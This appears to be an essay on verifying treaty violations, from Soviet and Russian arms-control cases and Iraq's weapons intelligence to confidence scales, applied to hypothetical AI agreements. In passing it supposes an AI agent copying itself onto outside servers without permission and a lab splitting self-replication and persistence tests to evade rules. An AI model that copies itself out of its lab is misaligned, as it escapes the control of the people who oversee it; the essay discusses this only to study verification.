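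The Soviet Union answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed anywhere. Photographs could show where the radar stood and which way it faced, but not what it was for. Soviet officials knew the answer was false. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, one of them, Vitaly Katayev, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty, because its antenna faced inward to cover a missile threat from the north-east. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*).

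The admission did not confirm the Americans' further warning that the radar could become the "battle manager" of a nationwide missile defence. Katayev's note suggests that it was meant for early warning, which was still a breach but a less alarming one.

By then US officials had spent years arguing about the consequences. In July 1988 government agencies recommended by three to two that Reagan declare a "material breach", which could have justified leaving the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* (1988). The United States also refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviets dismantled the radar. This pressure probably did more than the firmer wording to produce the admission.

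### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced that the United States had physical evidence that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxins as weapons in South-East Asia. Refugees, many of them Hmong villagers from Laos, had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that fell like rain and made people vomit and bleed. A leaf and stem from Cambodia had tested positive for trichothecenes, toxins that some fungi make. The Soviet Union denied the charge.

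Other scientists then examined samples of the yellow spots and found that they consisted largely of pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist at Yale, and their colleagues noticed that the pollen grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them, and proposed that the spots were bee droppings. Wild honeybees in the region leave the nest in large numbers and defecate in flight, often too high for people to see them. In 1984 the researchers were caught in a shower of droppings in Thailand. American officials suggested that the attackers had mixed pollen into the poison, but that wouldn't explain why the pollen was already digested.

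The toxin results were also poorly supported. Most of the positive ones came from a single university laboratory, and the US Army's laboratory and British government chemists could not confirm them after testing many more samples. An American team that went back to interview refugees could not confirm the reported attacks. All of this leaves very little support for the charge the United States made. It does not rule out an attack on the Hmong with some other chemical, and some analysts still believe there was one.

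The United States never withdrew that charge, and Reagan reaffirmed the finding on toxin weapons in his last compliance report. Withdrawing it was difficult partly because the 1984 finding accused the Soviets, in a single sentence, of having an offensive biological weapons programme and of involvement in using toxins abroad. The programme was real, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. With separate findings, the government could have dropped the toxin accusation and kept the other.

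The toxin finding also had the firmest wording in the table, including the radar finding, so the grades were a poor guide to which accusations would hold up. The "likely" finding on underground tests also held up poorly. Seismologists later concluded that American analysts had overestimated the size of Soviet explosions, because the rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves unusually well.

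### The Russian cruise missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Its inspections ended in 2001. The United States raised a suspected breach with Russia in 2013 and formally found a violation in July 2014, but did not publicly identify the missile. An American official, Christopher Ford, first gave its Russian designation, 9M729, in a speech on 29 November 2017, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*.

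A year later Dan Coats, the head of American intelligence, explained how analysts had inferred the violation. The treaty let a country test a missile from a fixed launcher on land to a range beyond 500 km if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Coats said in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation* that Russia first flew the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 km, then flew the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each test could look lawful on its own, but together they gave Russia a long-range missile that it could fire from a truck. The inference depends on both sets of tests using the same missile, and Coats' statement included no images or flight data that would let an outsider check this.

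The Diplomat (2018) reported that Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of violating the treaty itself, citing armed drones, target missiles and land-based launchers. Russia also demanded more information about the charge. Coats thought it was trying to find out how the Americans had detected the violation. That may be true, but an innocent state would also ask for the evidence, so other governments can learn almost nothing from the demand. Russia's silence about the fixed-launcher tests was more suspicious, since it could have explained its own tests without learning any American secrets. According to Coats, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed only after the United States published its designation, and then said that its range was legal.

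The treaty's commission for disputes met to discuss the issue in November 2016 and December 2017. The first meeting made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

In January 2019 Russia showed journalists and foreign military attachés a launcher and a missile container, and said the missile's range was 480 km. American and allied officials stayed away, arguing that a static display couldn't show how far the missile would fly. They were right, but they could have attended and asked to measure the fuel tank. The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

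The best public evidence came six years later, in October 2025, when Reuters reported Ukraine's claim that Russia was firing the 9M729 at it. A Ukrainian military official said that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but other governments can examine the wreckage.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

The most recent accusation concerns a much smaller event. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026), an American under secretary of state, said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had hidden its tests by *decoupling*, or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the rock. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the State Department had said in 2019 only that China "probably" carried out tests or experiments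 related to nuclear weapons, and had not concluded that China had broken its commitments.

The organisation that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty first said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. China quoted this in its defence, although the network can identify only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. On 17 February the organisation added that its stations had recorded two seismic events 12 seconds apart. CTBTO (2026) says both were far below this 500-tonne level and that these data alone could not show their cause with confidence.

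American officials estimated that the signal matched a nuclear explosion of about 10 tons in solid rock. Decoupling in rock can reduce the apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40, so a decoupled explosion could have been 200 to 400 tons. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, considers a yield of that size a strong sign of a nuclear test, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. This reasoning is partly circular, since the yield is that large only if one already assumes decoupling. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the charge. It found that the waves resembled those of an explosion, but noted that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it.

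Rombach also suggests that the later signal came from the cavity collapsing. The test-ban organisation's estimated locations for the two events are about 60 km apart, which doesn't fit a single cavity. Location estimates for such weak events are rough, so a collapse remains possible, but the data don't confirm one. By March nobody had announced any radioactive traces, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). An on-site inspection might settle the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. That requires nine more countries to ratify it, including China and the United States.

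The US government may well have better evidence than it has published. Ford, who once held DiNanno's post, finds the charge "highly credible" in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (2026), partly because officials seemed to know about China's preparations and not just the tremor. He writes that in 2020 his department's public report on China contained all it "had permission to say", and the rest went into a classified annex. Christopher Yeaw, the official who released the seismic details, would not tell a reporter whether more intelligence existed (NPR, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

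DiNanno made the accusation three months after President Trump had ordered American nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and China called the accusation a pretext. Independent evidence is more valuable because the United States may have had a motive to make the accusation. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). If it publishes the measurements, seismologists elsewhere can compare them with the 2020 signal.

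### How much cheating a government can afford to miss

A standard of proof governs when to accuse a country of a violation, but governments also have to decide, before they sign a treaty, how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. In the 1970s American officials asked for "adequate" verification. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said this meant detecting any evasion large enough to threaten American security in time to respond.

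Reagan's officials demanded "effective" verification instead, which they presented as stricter. But when Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, defined the word in 1988, he too required detecting militarily significant violations in time to deny the other side any benefit. The disagreement was over small violations. The December 1987 report, in Reagan Library (1987), said that "no violations of a treaty can be considered to be a minor matter". On that view, adequate verification leaves too many violations undetected, though no system can detect all of them.

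American and Soviet negotiators had already argued over inspections in 1963, while discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

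Science couldn't settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 unexplained tremors occurred each year and five were secret nuclear tests. Three random inspections would have about a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have about a 55% chance. Inspectors who picked the most suspicious tremors would do better. A seismologist could improve these estimates but couldn't say whether 28% was enough, because that depends on how dangerous five secret tests would be and how much spying the inspections would permit. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

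### What persuaded other governments

The Krasnoyarsk finding was the easiest for outsiders to check. Anyone with a photograph and a map could see, without trusting American intelligence, that the radar was somewhere the treaty didn't allow. The yellow rain allegations also left evidence that others could examine, but it weakened the US case. Allied laboratories tested samples and did not confirm the toxins, and a group of UN experts in 1982 could neither prove the allegations nor dismiss them.

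The INF evidence was secret, so the United States had to persuade its allies in private. Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, briefed NATO officials in Brussels in November 2018. On 4 December, NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the finding that Russia had violated the treaty, more than four years after the United States had made it. Most members probably relied on the same American intelligence, so the Dutch government's statement that it had confirmed the violation from its own information was stronger evidence than another endorsement.

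In the Chinese case, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge by 17 February, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). Rombach still advises Germany to take it seriously, partly because China has offered no convincing alternative explanation. The lack of an explanation is a sensible reason to press China to be more open but a poor basis for a breach finding, since a state that had not tested might also struggle to explain a tremor from 2020.

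### Accusing a rival's laboratory

Suppose an AI treaty forbids agents from copying themselves without permission. An informant in a rival country's laboratory gives the United States a log showing that an agent there copied itself onto outside servers. Only six employees could read the log. If the United States publishes it, the laboratory will quickly find the informant. If it says only that it is "aware" of the breach, other governments have to rely on its record, which includes the yellow rain accusations and the later mistake about Iraq's weapons.

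Their best option is to use the informant's log as a lead and look for evidence outside the laboratory. The companies that own the servers may have records of the copies, which they can show to anyone. The public case would then rest on evidence that can be disclosed without endangering anyone, although the laboratory may still wonder how investigators knew where to look.

Publishing a few details can also help. Naming the 9M729 made it harder for Russia to deny that the missile existed, and naming the AI model and the date could force the laboratory to answer a specific charge. But publishing a secret project name that only six people know would endanger the informant nearly as much as publishing the log.

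The laboratory might also divide its work the way Russia divided its tests. It could show that an agent can copy itself inside a sealed network, then test on the open internet whether a harmless program can survive attempts to remove it. Each experiment might be lawful, and an accuser would have to prove that the laboratory meant to combine the two abilities in one agent.

Treaty drafters can reduce the need for secret evidence by basing rules on things outsiders can see. Daley considers a rule requiring states to declare large training runs and let others monitor them. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and an agreement could require their operators to hand over logs. An undeclared run would then be an observable violation, like the prohibited location of the Krasnoyarsk radar. But Daley warns that every improvement in monitoring may also reveal more of a rival's secrets,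 the same difficulty that divided the negotiators in 1963. Monitoring training runs also wouldn't detect an agent that copied itself after training.

If the informant's log remains the only evidence, the Americans can show it privately to allies and state publicly how confident they are in each charge. They might be sure, for example, that the agent left the laboratory but unsure whether anyone there had allowed it. Other governments could reasonably demand access on that basis, but they shouldn't treat it as a finding of breach until someone other than the accuser has examined the evidence.

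## The mistaken finding on Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 after declaring that it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. International inspectors were still checking these claims when the war began. Afterwards the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, found only some chemical munitions from before 1991. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical stocks in 1991 and had not tried to revive its nuclear programme since.

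### What Iraq had to prove

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 ordered Iraq to declare its banned weapons and give them up for supervised destruction. Iraq hid part of its arsenal, then secretly destroyed much of it. Resolution 1441 of November 2002 gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had to hand over any remaining weapons or produce convincing evidence that it had none left, which reversed the normal rule that the accuser must prove its case.

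Iraq did violate these rules, as the Security Council stated in Resolution 1441. It had also built a missile that flew up to 183 km in tests, beyond the 150 km limit. But the finding that Iraq still had chemical or biological weapons came from the United States and Britain, not the Security Council.

Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, the UN inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. *An Update on Inspection* (Blix, 2003) described a typical gap in Iraq's records. Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document counted only 13,000. The missing 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix said in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (2003) that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist." Iraq might have kept the bombs, destroyed them without records, or miscounted.

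The CIA's public paper *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) said that Iraq's production capacity and gaps in its weapons accounting "strongly suggest" a stockpile of chemical agents. The classified estimate put the stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the 2005 report of a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, traces both figures. The lower one came from a 1999 estimate of 10 to 100 tonnes, which analysts had derived from accounting gaps, so the old maximum had in effect become the new minimum. The upper one reflected factors such as the size of Iraq's stocks before 1991.

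The gaps proved that Iraq had failed to account for its weapons, but they were poor evidence that it still had them. Secretly destroying the weapons would have left much the same gaps as secretly storing them, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

### Curveball

"Curveball" was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. When German intelligence questioned him, he claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed on his statements, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency distributed them in almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

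Doubts about the Iraqi source code-named Curveball began early. An American official who met him for a medical check in May 2000 noticed that he seemed hungover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service said it was inclined to believe much of his account, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images also showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put it up temporarily to deceive the satellites.

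The estimate cited several sources on the laboratories, but apart from Curveball there were only three, with one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report. Both the estimate and the speech that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, gave to the Security Council on 5 February 2003 used that report. Curveball's story also made some analysts more confident that Iraq had *chemical* weapons, though he had told them nothing directly about those.

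CIA officers argued over Curveball's reliability in December 2002, and senior officials later gave conflicting accounts of who had heard the doubts. The WMD Commission found no evidence that anyone told Powell about them, though he spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove weak material from his speech. Curveball claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a laboratory in 1998, but investigators learned after the war that he had been abroad at the time. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports in May. Two trailers found in Iraq, which he had said resembled the laboratories, were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

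### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The Energy Department, which employs the government's nuclear specialists, thought they were for artillery rockets. They had the same dimensions and alloy as the tubes in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996. Iraq was also seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, about ten times what it would need to produce material for one bomb a year.

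The CIA became more confident that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for centrifuges because the US Army's rocket specialists called their use in rockets "highly unlikely". The specialists did not know the dimensions of Iraq's existing rockets. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided what the tubes were for. It dismissed Iraq's explanation that they were for rockets as a cover story, and so treated evidence for that explanation as evidence of deception.

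This time, readers of the classified estimate could see the doubts about the tubes, because it recorded objections from the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau. But the Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, based on other evidence that was even weaker. One of its analysts told the WMD Commission that there had been no political pressure, but said the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't reviving the programme. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, although it couldn't fully explain why Iraq had demanded such precise manufacturing.

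### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq uranium. On page 24, the October 2002 intelligence estimate described a possible deal for up to 500 tons and said its status was unknown. Sixty pages later, the State Department's intelligence bureau called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious", according to the declassified excerpts in *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002).

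Papers supposedly documenting a deal for Iraq to buy uranium from Niger reached the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon doubted that they were genuine, but the CIA didn't examine them for months. In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress, citing the British government, that Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa.

The IAEA received the papers in February and compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government. The papers contained many errors, and one mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. On 7 March the IAEA told the Security Council that the papers were "not authentic" (IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*). *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick, 2003) reported this the next day. On 11 March the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger*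 (2003) accepted the conclusion, but only in April, after the invasion, did the CIA withdraw its three original reports, which it had found relied on the same forgeries. Britain maintained that it had other intelligence, but the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991.

### Trucks in satellite images

Powell's speech included satellite images of a munitions depot. He identified a truck there as a chemical decontamination vehicle and said that a later image showed the site after Iraq had cleaned it up for inspectors. Nine days later Blix raised an objection that Powell had not mentioned. He told the Council that the two images were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine.

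Analysts had made a similar inference for the October estimate. A distinctive type of tanker truck had accompanied chemical weapons in the 1980s, so they took its presence at depots in 2002 as a sign of chemical shipments. They inferred from the number of shipments that the army already had the weapons, and therefore that Iraq had restarted production. The whole argument failed if the trucks were carrying something else. The WMD Commission also found that satellites had been photographing suspect sites more often, which may have made activity appear to increase. The Iraq Survey Group inspected the two sites with the strongest signs of chemical shipments and found no chemical munitions at either.

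### The estimate and its public version

Congress requested the estimate in September 2002, during the debate about going to war. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* notes that the agencies had never before produced an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They finished it within weeks, and the CIA released its public paper on 4 October. The two texts differ in some important ways:

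| Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes | "Iraq has continued" them |
| "We lack specific information on many key aspects" | Specific information on many aspects "is yet to be uncovered" |
| The Air Force's intelligence director disagrees that Iraq's drones are mainly for chemical or biological attack | "Most analysts believe" the drones are probably for delivering biological agents |
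| The State Department's bureau finds the evidence of a revived nuclear programme inadequate, and explains why | "Most analysts assess" that Iraq is reviving the programme |

The phrase "yet to be uncovered" presents what the agencies didn't know as a hint that the weapons were there to find. "Most analysts" at least shows that there was disagreement, but readers couldn't tell that the dissenter on drones was the Air Force, which presumably knew most about aircraft. The public paper was occasionally more careful than the estimate. It said the chemical agents Iraq was producing "probably" included sarin and VX, while the estimate listed them without "probably".

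The Senate committee nevertheless concluded that the public paper exaggerated and distorted the classified evidence, as Priest (2004) reported in *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data*. Some of the certainty may have predated the estimate. The National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), written in July with the same title as the public paper, already stated that Iraq "has stockpiles" of chemical and biological agents.

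### What the inspectors found

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. By mid-February 2003, UNMOVIC had made more than 400 unannounced inspections at over 300 sites and had found a small number of empty chemical munitions but no weapons of mass destruction. Some intelligence tips led to sites with nothing prohibited, though one led to a private home containing documents about uranium enrichment. By 7 March, the IAEA had made 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. It also judged that the aluminium tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges.

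On the same day, Blix reported in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003) that his teams had found no evidence of mobile or underground weapons facilities, and that resolving the main remaining questions would take months. Inspectors left on 18 March and the war began the next day (Blix, *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, 2003).

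These results changed few minds in Washington or London, partly because officials were ready to attribute them to concealment. The CIA had already interpreted years of fruitless searches by earlier inspectors, in a memorandum, as a sign that the mobile laboratories were "well hidden". Analysts also remembered discovering in 1991 that Iraq's nuclear programme was far larger than they had thought. And the inspectors kept reporting, correctly, that Iraq had not accounted for its old weapons, which supporters of war could quote.

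Some of this resistance was reasonable. Suppose a government was 90% sure that Iraq had banned weapons, and thought inspectors had a 50% chance of finding some by March if they existed. If the inspectors found none, its confidence should have fallen to about 82%, or to 89% if it had given them only a 10% chance.

The work on the tubes and the Niger papers should have mattered more, because it removed some of the original reasons for being 90% sure. Yet Powell repeated the claim about the tubes at the Council on 7 March, just after the IAEA had rejected it (Democracy Now!'s *US UK Relied on Forged Document* (2003)).

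### What the inquiries concluded

In July 2004 the US Senate Intelligence Committee found that the estimate's main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying reports. The committee also faulted the agencies for not explaining their uncertainty to policymakers (Kerr, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, 2004). The estimate contained caveats, but readers could easily miss how little evidence supported its main claims.

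The WMD Commission thought it was reasonable for analysts to suspect Iraq, given its record, but criticized them because this hypothesis had "hardened into a presumption". Analysts then demanded proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons, turning Iraq's legal duty to account for its weapons into a test of whether it had any.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the sudden shift in the October estimate suggested, but did not prove, undue influence. As the Energy Department analyst's remark shows, the question is hard to settle because people may avoid an unwelcome conclusion without being told to. Politicians also went beyond what the agencies had told them. A later Senate report, which Crail describes in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, found that intelligence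 available at the time did not support several of the administration's claims.

Britain's Iraq Inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 that the government had presented its judgements about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. It also found that neither the intelligence committee nor policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had them.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, thought the basic judgement was plausible on the evidence but that analysts held it too firmly. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, lied about them, and endured years of sanctions while obstructing inspectors. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably wouldn't have led them to the opposite conclusion. If so, a careful body in October 2002 might have found that Iraq probably had banned weapons. That finding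 would have met the balance of probabilities and still been wrong, which is a strong reason not to go to war on that standard.

According to Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, Jervis also argued that presidents want confidence from their analysts, both to sell a policy and to reassure themselves, so an honest "probably" might not have been welcome either. American agencies have since adopted rules for stating confidence.

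### Four tests for an AI case

Suppose a regulator orders a developer to delete every copy of a dangerous model. The developer's records show that it made 40 copies and deleted 37. The regulator can find that the developer failed to account for three copies, but before declaring that it still has them, the regulator should apply four tests:

1. *Are the sources independent?* The regulator should count reports with a shared origin only once, and withdraw a false report from every document that used it. A tip about a hidden copy shouldn't also make the regulator more confident of an unrelated charge.
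2. *Is dissent in writing?* The regulator should publish any dissent, as the OPCW failed to do over Douma, and give the dissenter's expertise and reasons. If a storage engineer thinks the missing copies are a logging error, "most staff disagree" is not an adequate summary.
3. *Has someone stated the alternative?* One member of staff should write the best case that the developer deleted all 40 copies and failed to log three deletions.
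4. *What would change the conclusion?* The regulator should write this down before it searches. Storage bills that fell by the right amount on the right date might count, as might a clean search of every data centre the developer rents. If the regulator would treat a clean search as proof of clever hiding, it has no reason to search.

The developer also needs a realistic way to prove its innocence. In early 2003 Iraq was digging up bombs it said it had destroyed in 1991, and it gave inspectors the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying its chemical weapons. Deleted files leave much less evidence to recover, so the regulator should have an inspector present when the developer deletes them.

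## How climate scientists and intelligence analysts state confidence

In 2011 the IAEA said that the bombed building at Dair Alzour was "very likely" a reactor, but gave no figure. In climate reports, that phrase means a probability of at least 90%, while American intelligence analysts today use it for 80% to 95%. Both professions have written rules for telling governments about things they can't be sure of. Under these rules, they separate how probable a claim is from how good the grounds for that probability are.

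Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and someone who has just picked up a bent one may both estimate a 50% chance of heads. Ten heads in a row should barely change the first person's estimate but should change the second person's considerably.

### The three scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, states confidence using a scale set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. British analysts use a "probability yardstick", which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes.

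| IPCC | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% |
| **Very likely: 90–100%** | **Very likely: 80–95%** | **Highly likely: about 80–90%** ("very likely" is not a term) |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% |
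| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% |

A claim that is 85% probable is therefore "likely" to the IPCC and "very likely" to US intelligence analysts. The IPCC's "likely" sets only a minimum probability, so its range overlaps with those of stronger terms.

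### Confidence as a separate judgement

IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this choice, and the level is not a probability. They normally attach a likelihood to an outcome only if their confidence is high or very high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those two ratings. They must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

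Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a shared view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Any panel on an AI incident could easily do the same.

Under Directive 203, an analyst's confidence rests on the quality and quantity of the sources, the logic, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that the evidence is thin or that an attack is unlikely. The National Intelligence University notes that Congress had demanded clearer statements of uncertainty in 2004, partly because the Iraq estimate used confidence language without explaining it.

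British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, and add a sentence explaining the source of the remaining doubt and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. A body investigating an AI incident should include the same kind of sentence, because it shows investigators which log or witness to ask for next.

*Confident, likely, or both* reports criticism that IPCC authors applied their system inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. A commentary in The Cipher Brief argues that American analysts seldom consult the Directive 203 scale and find it cumbersome.

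### What readers take from the words

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". The head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shocked the planner, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from about 20–80 to 80–20.

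Kent made a chart that set "almost certain" at about 93% and "probable" at about 75%. He wanted to reserve "possible", with no adjective, for things whose odds nobody could estimate. Colleagues he called "poets" resisted, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a CIA history.

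Later experiments measured the problem in ordinary readers. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers in Illinois 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the authors meant. Some volunteers had no guide, some could open the IPCC's table, and others saw a range printed beside each term. The share of best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's definitions was 53% without the printed ranges and 41% with them. A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Readers without the ranges typically took "very unlikely" to mean 33%, more than three times the IPCC's maximum.

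*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study that found the same pattern in almost 11,000 responses from 24 countries, in 17 languages. When the definitions were in a separate table, 19% of readers' estimates for "very likely" matched the IPCC's definition. The share rose to 37% when "greater than 90%" was printed beside the words. Across all four terms tested, it rose from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Printing the number is easy and clearly helps, but most estimates still fell outside the printed range.

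Another remedy is to redefine the words to fit how people use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built two such scales from Americans' answers and tested them on British and Australian ones. Between 41% and 50% of estimates fitted the new scales, compared with 25% to 27% for the IPCC's. Part of the gain probably comes from wider ranges, since "very likely" began at 65% or 75% on the new scales. These scales would also be awkward for a tribunal. "Likely" began at 40% or 45%, so a breach could be "likely" without meeting the balance of probabilities.

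Readers can also agree on a probability but disagree about what event it describes. The 2009 study gives the example of a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents, where people may differ over what counts as large. The Beijing scientists' red line on cyberattacks has the same weakness in the phrase "serious financial losses", and adding a percentage would not define "serious".

### Whether the probabilities prove accurate

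An analyst is well calibrated if about 80% of the things they call 80% probable turn out to be true. David Mandel and Alan Barnes, in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts against later events and found very good calibration. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. Ho and colleagues note that only 29.5% of the forecasts implied certainty, so the analysts weren't simply forecasting sure things.

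This is encouraging, but it comes from one country's analysts and from forecasts that could later be checked. Findings about past events are often never confirmed or refuted, and the one about Dair Alzour took 15 years to settle. A body that judges AI incidents should still record its probabilities, since it will eventually be able to check some of them when developers confess or lose lawsuits.

### Low confidence about COVID-19

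In August 2021, ODNI published a summary of US intelligence agencies' views on the origin of COVID-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought, with low confidence, that the first infection most likely came from an animal. The FBI thought, with moderate confidence, that it most likely came from a laboratory incident. Three agencies couldn't choose between the two. By June 2023 the Energy Department also thought a laboratory incident was most likely, though for different reasons than the FBI. In January 2025 the CIA, previously undecided, judged with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, and added that both remained plausible. Officials said the agency had no new evidence and had reassessed what it already had.

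The CIA could consider a laboratory origin of COVID-19 the more probable explanation and still have "low confidence" in that judgement, because the term meant that the evidence was thin and the judgement could easily change. The CIA did not say how much more probable, and its wording would fit either 55% or 80%. German newspapers reported in March 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had been more specific in 2020, putting the probability of a laboratory origin at 80% to 95%.

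The number of agencies on each side can't substitute for the missing probability, because the agencies drew on much of the same intelligence and five that agree haven't reached their conclusions independently. The published sentences also combine "low confidence" with "most likely", which Directive 203 forbids. IPCC authors normally wouldn't have given a likelihood on such weak grounds.

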